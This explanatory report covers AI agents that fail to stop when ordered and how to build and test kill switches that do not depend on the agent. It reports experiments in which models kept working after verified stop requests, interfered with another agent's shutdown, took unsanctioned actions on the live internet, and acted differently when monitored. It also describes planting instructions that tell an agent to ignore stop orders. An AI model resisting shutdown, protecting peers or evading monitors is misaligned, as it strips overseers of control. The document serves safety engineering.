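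The biggest practical problem is the effect on legitimate users. Suppose 1,000 agents using GPT-5.2 visit a site and ten of them are harmful. At the benchmark's rates for that model, AutoGuard would halt about five of the harmful agents and prevent about 560 legitimate tasks from succeeding, or more than 100 for each harmful agent halted. Lee and colleagues suggest putting the signal only on sensitive pages, such as those for payments or bulk downloads. This would disrupt fewer legitimate tasks, but people have legitimate reasons to send agents to those pages too.

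The method also relies on a weakness that attackers exploit with hidden instructions and that developers are trying to fix. An agent that learns to ignore text from strangers will be safer for its owner but harder for anyone else to stop with written instructions.

### Four explanations for not stopping

Researchers have suggested that models fail to stop because they are strongly inclined to finish their task, misinterpret their instructions, are trying to preserve themselves, or are playing a role.

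Eagerness to finish explains the maths experiment well. The DeepMind team found that its three models complied when the shutdown request came after they had finished the problems. In the tests by Biyani and colleagues, models were most likely to stop when told that the task had been cancelled, presumably because there was nothing left to finish. Some models treated a stop order as a reason to hurry. When told to stop because its budget was nearly used up, Kimi K3 wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". But eagerness to finish cannot explain why agents with no task interfered with another agent's shutdown.

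Confusion also explains part of the results, since clearer wording made such a difference. On Terminal-Bench, the most common stated reason for not complying was that the request looked suspicious. On SWE-chat, however, about 61% of the failures came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. Some of these were probably procedural mistakes, because in 18.5% of the SWE-chat failures that Biyani and colleagues classified by reason, the agent agreed to stop but chose the option to postpone. In another 25.8%, the agent prioritized its task.

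The evidence for self-preservation is weaker. If models valued their own survival, the threat of being wiped and replaced should have made them resist more, but it had no effect in the DeepMind test. A stable wish to survive also should not cause resistance to jump from 2% to 83% because a message mentions another model. However, models might prefer to stay on and comply only because clear instructions outweigh that preference. A model that complies when told that shutdown has top priority could still resist when it hasn't been told this.

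Models may also be playing a role they learned from human writing, in which characters often protect their companions. According to Fortune (2026), the peer-preservation researchers raised a similar possibility and also suggested that models may have a general aversion to harming other agents. Peter Wallich of the Constellation Institute is more sceptical. Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026) quotes his view that "models are just doing weird things" that people should try to understand better. Role-playing would explain why agents interfered less when shutdown seemed routine, since a routine shutdown offers little drama to act out. It would still be a problem in practice, because an agent acting out a story can leave a real agent running.

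The models' behaviour probably has different causes in different experiments. Eagerness to finish and confusion explain most of what models do when someone interrupts a task, but their behaviour towards other agents remains largely unexplained.

A better experiment would vary the possible causes separately. Researchers could randomly vary whether an agent has work left, whether the shutdown is permanent, and whether it affects the agent itself, a partner or an ordinary backup program. If agents interfered just as often to protect the backup program, neither survival nor loyalty to other AI systems would explain the behavior well. If permanence mattered only when an AI system was at risk, it would be more plausible that agents were acting to preserve themselves or other AI systems.

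To test for role-playing, researchers could place the same shutdown in an ordinary work session and in an obviously dramatic scene. Biyani and colleagues show that fairly realistic tests are possible. They had two other AI models estimate the probability that each transcript came from a test. The average estimate was 0.79 for the SWE-chat transcripts, close to the 0.81 for genuine records of use, and about 0.95 or higher for both benchmarks. The tested models may still have recognized the tests, since the judges were different models.

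Asking models why they continued is less useful. On SWE-bench, models gave no reason in just over half the failures, and Biyani and colleagues warn that a stated reason may not be the real one.

### From laboratory rates to a working switch

None of these percentages is an estimate of how often deployed agents resist shutdown. Researchers often choose conditions likely to provoke resistance, which makes the rates too high for ordinary use. But models may behave better when they suspect a test, which would make the rates too low. Biyani and colleagues tested only software work, and only goals given to the model as part of its task. An agent that had acquired a harmful goal in training might resist more.

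Even a low rate matters when a company runs many agents. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate on Terminal-Bench was 0.3%, which would mean three or four of 1,200 agents carrying on after a verified request to stop.

A kill switch should therefore not need the agent's cooperation. If a separate, conventional program checks the signature on a stop command and ends the process, the agent stops even if the model misreads the command, keeps working on its task or is playing a role. The program can reject any command without a valid signature, so developers don't have to choose between a model that ignores genuine requests and one that obeys forged ones.

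When several agents work together, none should have permission to block another's shutdown, and no shutdown should depend on an agent agreeing to carry it out. An AI monitor can still raise the alarm, but an ordinary program or a person should act on it.

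## How to test a kill switch, and what a passed test proves

An emergency stop may go unused for years and can develop a fault without anyone noticing. Fail-safe wiring makes many faults visible by halting the system, but others stay hidden, such as welded contacts on a machine or, in software, a revocation program whose login has expired. Engineers therefore rate a safety device by its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it will not work when needed. Regular tests lower this probability by finding hidden faults before an emergency.

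### How often a hidden fault is present

Suppose hidden faults disable a switch at a steady rate of λ a year, and staff test it every *T* years and repair any fault they find. The switch works just after a test, and the chance that it has failed then rises to about λ*T* by the time of the next one. For an emergency at a random moment:

*average probability of failure on demand ≈ λT / 2*

If a switch develops one hidden fault every ten years on average (λ = 0.1 per year), its average chance of failing when needed is about 5% with yearly tests and 0.4% with monthly tests. *Partial Proof Testing Example*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, uses the same approximation but limits it to devices that face a real demand no more than about once a year.

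These figures assume that the test would find every fault. In an illustrative example from HSE, a shut-off valve develops 0.016 dangerous faults a year and gets a full test every four years, so its probability of failure is 3.2%. Adding a partial test every three months, which can find just over half of those faults, reduces this to 1.5%. Even hourly partial tests could not bring it below about 1.4%, because the faults they miss can still go undetected for up to four years. A company would have the same problem if it pressed stop on its invoice agent every evening but never checked that the bank was rejecting the agent's revoked login.

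A stop also depends on several parts all working. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, add together the failure probabilities of the sensor, the logic that reads it and the device that acts, provided each is small. If an agent's monitor fails 3% of the time, the program that sends the stop command 1% and the cut-offs 1%, the stop fails about 5% of the time. Perfect cut-offs would only reduce that to about 4%.

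Repairs can add more risk of failure than hidden faults do. In one of Lundteigen and Rausand's examples, a pair of safety devices has a 0.003% chance of failing because of hidden faults. Taking both out of service for a month whenever one needs repair adds about 0.15 percentage points, more than fifty times as much. Isolating only the broken device avoids nearly all of this added risk, and so does shutting down the equipment until the repair is complete. Agents should stay off while their kill switch is under repair, unless another one can stop them.

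### Why a second switch helps less than expected

If two switches have independent faults and staff test both on the same day each year, both will be broken about 0.33% of the time, or (λ*T*)²/3. This is higher than the 0.25% you get by multiplying 5% by 5%, because each switch is most likely to be broken just before the next test, which is the same moment for both.

Common-cause failures make a bigger difference. If a tenth of all faults disable both switches at once, those faults alone add 0.5%.

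| Arrangement, with one hidden fault per switch every ten years | Chance that no switch works when needed |
|---|---|
| One switch, tested yearly | 5% |
| One switch, tested monthly | 0.4% |
| Two independent switches, tested yearly | 0.3% |
| Two switches, a tenth of faults shared, tested yearly on the same day | 0.8% |
| The same two switches, each tested yearly but six months apart | 0.4% |
| The same two switches, tested monthly | 0.04% |

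Testing one switch every month is better than adding a second and testing both once a year. Holding the two yearly tests six months apart also helps, because a fault shared by both switches then stays hidden for six months at most, provided that staff who find a fault in one switch immediately check the other.

When a system has backup parts, faults shared between parts tend to cause most of its failures. Lundteigen and Rausand calculate that in a system of three devices, at least two of which must work, shared faults account for about 87% of the probability of failure, even though only a tenth of faults are shared.

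Kill switches for AI systems can share faults in many ways. A company may have one switch that ends an agent's process and another that revokes its credentials, but administrators may have to log in to both through the same identity service. If that service is down, neither switch works. Both may also run in a single cloud account, which an intruder could lock, or depend on alerts from one monitoring model, so that an attack it misses would trigger neither. If half of all faults were shared, two switches tested yearly would both fail about 2.6% of the time, roughly half as often as one switch alone.

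### What a run of clean stops proves

Makers of industrial valves can estimate the failure rate λ from years of records, but a company with a new kill switch usually has only its own tests. If the switch fails in a fraction *p* of attempts, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So after *n* such tests without a failure, *p* could still be as high as about 3/*n* at 95% confidence, a result known as the rule of three.

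A run of 300 clean stops supports, at most, the claim that the switch fails less than 1% of the time. A switch that fails once in 200 attempts would pass all 300 tests about 22% of the time. Supporting a claim of 99.9% reliability takes about 3,000 clean stops. A single failure in 300 tests raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 1% to about 1.6%.

Twelve clean monthly tests are consistent with a failure rate as high as 22%. The earlier figure of 0.4% for monthly tests was lower because it assumed a known fault rate, which a year of these tests alone cannot establish.

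Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that did not show up in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects, as well as how many patients they studied. Similarly, 300 passed kill switch tests prove little if the testers only checked that a dashboard light turned red.

The tests also have to be independent. Pressing the button 300 times in one afternoon mostly repeats a test of that afternoon's set-up. Halting 1,200 agents with one command doesn't count as 1,200 tests either, because a single server may have carried the command to all of them.

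Operators can easily collect more evidence by using the kill switch for the agent's ordinary shutdown every evening. This gives 300 stops in less than a year, under varied conditions. However, it doesn't test whether someone would notice trouble and decide to act.

### The stand-down drill

In November 2026, Homeland Security News Wire carried a proposal for a fuller test, called a stand-down drill. An organisation tells an agent to stop, then checks that it has lost access to all systems and has stopped all activity. Under the proposal, agents should get no access until the organisation is sure they will obey such an order. The article is aimed especially at buyers in national security and critical infrastructure.

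In the same month, Tsipursky, in *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, described how a network operator could run a similar drill. An employee asks a test agent to make several harmless, simulated changes, including a notice waiting to go to a supplier and an account update in a queue. Halfway through, the operator withdraws the agent's permission. Someone then checks independently whether:

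- the queued actions stopped;
- the agent's credentials no longer work;
- any tasks it had delegated were also cancelled;
- the logs recorded what happened.

Withdrawing permission partway through a task matters because an idle agent has no queued or delegated work and is therefore easy to stop. Tsipursky also suggests hiding a malicious instruction in a document the agent must summarise. An operator could combine the two tests by hiding an instruction to ignore any order to stop.

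The drill has to include agents working as a group, because together they can do things that none does alone. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were meant to work separately, and tests of one agent at a time would not have shown how they used a message board. In a group drill, the operator could stop one agent during a shared task and see whether another takes over its work. The operator could then stop the whole group and check the shared files for instructions that a new agent might pick up.

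Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* describes how a failed drill could appear to succeed. In its hypothetical case, an officer suspends a military logistics system's authority to redirect shipments. The main screen confirms the order, but a delegated agent keeps making changes through a separate service. The article argues that defence programmes should have to confirm a stop from independent records and show that staff can continue essential work without the AI system.

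It also recounts a real stop by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. In a cybersecurity evaluation, agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. After the institute noticed unusual data transfers on July 28, 2026, it ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. This is encouraging, but the hour appears to start when staff noticed the transfers, so the time from the first unsanctioned action to the stop was longer.

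### What to record

A full drill for the agent that pays invoices would produce five results.

| Result | How to measure it | What could make it look better than it is |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping time | From the first planted wrong payment to the last action that any service received | Starting the clock when someone presses the button |
| Agents still running | A count of processes and cloud jobs that does not rely on the agents' reports | Counting only the agents on the official list |
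| Credentials still valid | An attempt to use each one, including in sessions that were already open | Trusting the message that says they have been revoked |
| Damage from the stop | Half-finished payments, late orders and other work that the stop interrupted | Running the drill when there is little work to interrupt |
| Recovery | The time until staff can pay urgent invoices by hand, and until the agent can safely restart | Counting a restart as recovery before anyone has checked the records |

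Staff who know when a drill is coming will be watching for it, so an announced drill is a poor measure of how long they would normally take to notice trouble. A surprise drill measures this better, but somebody has to be ready to end it if it starts to cause real harm.

Someone outside the team that runs the agent should also check the results. Tsipursky recommends an outside evaluator, who can verify that access has ended even when a supplier reports that everything is fine, and California's governor has called for continuing independent checks of emergency shutoffs. The evaluator needs separate evidence, such as the bank's own record of login attempts, because an evaluator who relies on the company's dashboard will miss anything it fails to record.

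### How many organisations could stop an agent

Most of the available figures come from surveys by companies that sell AI security or management products, and these surveys record what respondents believe rather than what happened in a drill.

Few organisations seem able to stop an agent automatically. Salt Security surveyed more than 380 security and technology professionals, and only 17.5% said they could do so if an agent began to behave unexpectedly, according to ITPro's *AI agents have a mind of their own*. Most could intervene only by hand or by taking the whole application offline.

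Kiteworks' *2026 Data Security and Compliance Risk* (2026), a survey of 459 professionals by a company that sells data-security software, gives two figures for the share of organisations that have a kill switch. One is 30%, with a kill switch defined as a formal, documented ability to terminate an agent. The other is 21%, with the remaining 79% described as having no automated way to terminate an agent. Kiteworks' *AI Governance Gap Continues Growing* (2026) describes the same 79% as lacking a *tested* kill switch, which could include organisations that have an untested one. The survey also found that 23% of organisations with AI in production had never tested their ability to terminate an agent.

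Writer, which sells a platform for AI agents, included 1,200 executives in a survey that ended in January. Its *Enterprise AI adoption in 2026* (2026) reports that 35% of executives admitted they could not immediately "pull the plug" on a rogue agent. The report also gives a figure of 23% who can't stop one. The figures may differ because some executives could stop an agent, but not immediately.

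Finding a rogue agent can take much longer than stopping it. TechRadar's *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent has gone rogue* reports on a Harris Poll of 685 chief information officers for Dataiku, an AI software company. Among those in Britain, 68% thought it would take more than 24 hours to identify a rogue agent and limit its impact. An agent that acts every two seconds can take 43,200 actions in 24 hours.

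Organisations may also be overconfident. In a survey of IT leaders by the monitoring company WanAware, reported in IT Brew's *How to catch and kill a rogue agent*, about 90% said they could find and remove rogue agents, but only 26% believed they could work out within minutes what effect the agents had had. Economist Enterprise's *AI agents are breaking things and organisations know it* (2026), supported by the data-recovery company Rubrik, surveyed more than 800 business decision-makers and found that only 30% of organisations had robust, fully tested ways to reverse what their agents had done.

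The surveys differ too much in wording and respondents to give a single rate of readiness. The vendors also all benefit if customers feel unprepared. Still, many organisations probably rely on stopping agents by hand and do not know how long that would take.

### Where the statistics break down

The formula λ*T*/2 assumes that faults appear at a steady rate, as they roughly do when metal parts corrode. Software mostly fails because someone changes it. Suppose a company makes 20 changes to its agents between monthly tests, and each has a 1% chance of disabling the kill switch. The switch will be broken about 10% of the time, and just before a test the chance that it is broken will be about 18%. The company should therefore repeat the test after any change to a model, tool or login that the switch depends on, as well as on a schedule. Knight Capital moved a counter in 2005 without retesting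 the old function that relied on it, and the fault stayed hidden for seven years.

The average probability of failure also assumes that emergencies come at random. Lundteigen and Rausand point out that this probability is also the share of time a device is out of action. A probability of 0.27% means about 118 hours in five years. An accident is unlikely to fall within those hours, but an attacker who knows when they are can wait for them. Against such an attacker, the length of the longest gap in protection is the important figure, however good the average is.

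A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Financial Express cites a Computerworld report on research suggesting that some AI systems do so when they know someone is monitoring them. If a model stops because it recognises a drill, 300 clean stops show only that it fails to stop in less than 1% of drills, and more drills of the same kind would not help. Axios notes that researchers do not yet know whether people can stop a system designed to evade them.

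A credential or hardware cut-off does not depend on the model's cooperation, so it largely avoids the problem of a model recognising the test. A bank, for example, will reject a revoked key either way. To check this, an operator can run a drill with the model replaced by a simple script that ignores every request to stop and keeps trying to make payments. If all its payments fail, the result doesn't depend on any model's good behaviour. But the script won't look for other routes, and a capable model might have found a second key that nobody knew to revoke.

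Neither kind of cut-off solves the other two problems. A software update can give agents a new login that the revocation program does not cover, and the hardware switch may not reach a new server. An attacker can also wait until the identity service is down for maintenance, although a separate power switch would still work then.

The protection is weaker if the cut-off depends on a monitor to trigger it. IT Brew describes Nvidia's Sentry, launched in September 2026, as hardware-level protection meant to monitor agents and quarantine those that go outside their boundaries. Even if the quarantine holds perfectly, a model that behaves well whenever it detects monitoring may never trigger it. Operators should therefore test separately how reliably the monitor detects trouble and how reliably the cut-off works.
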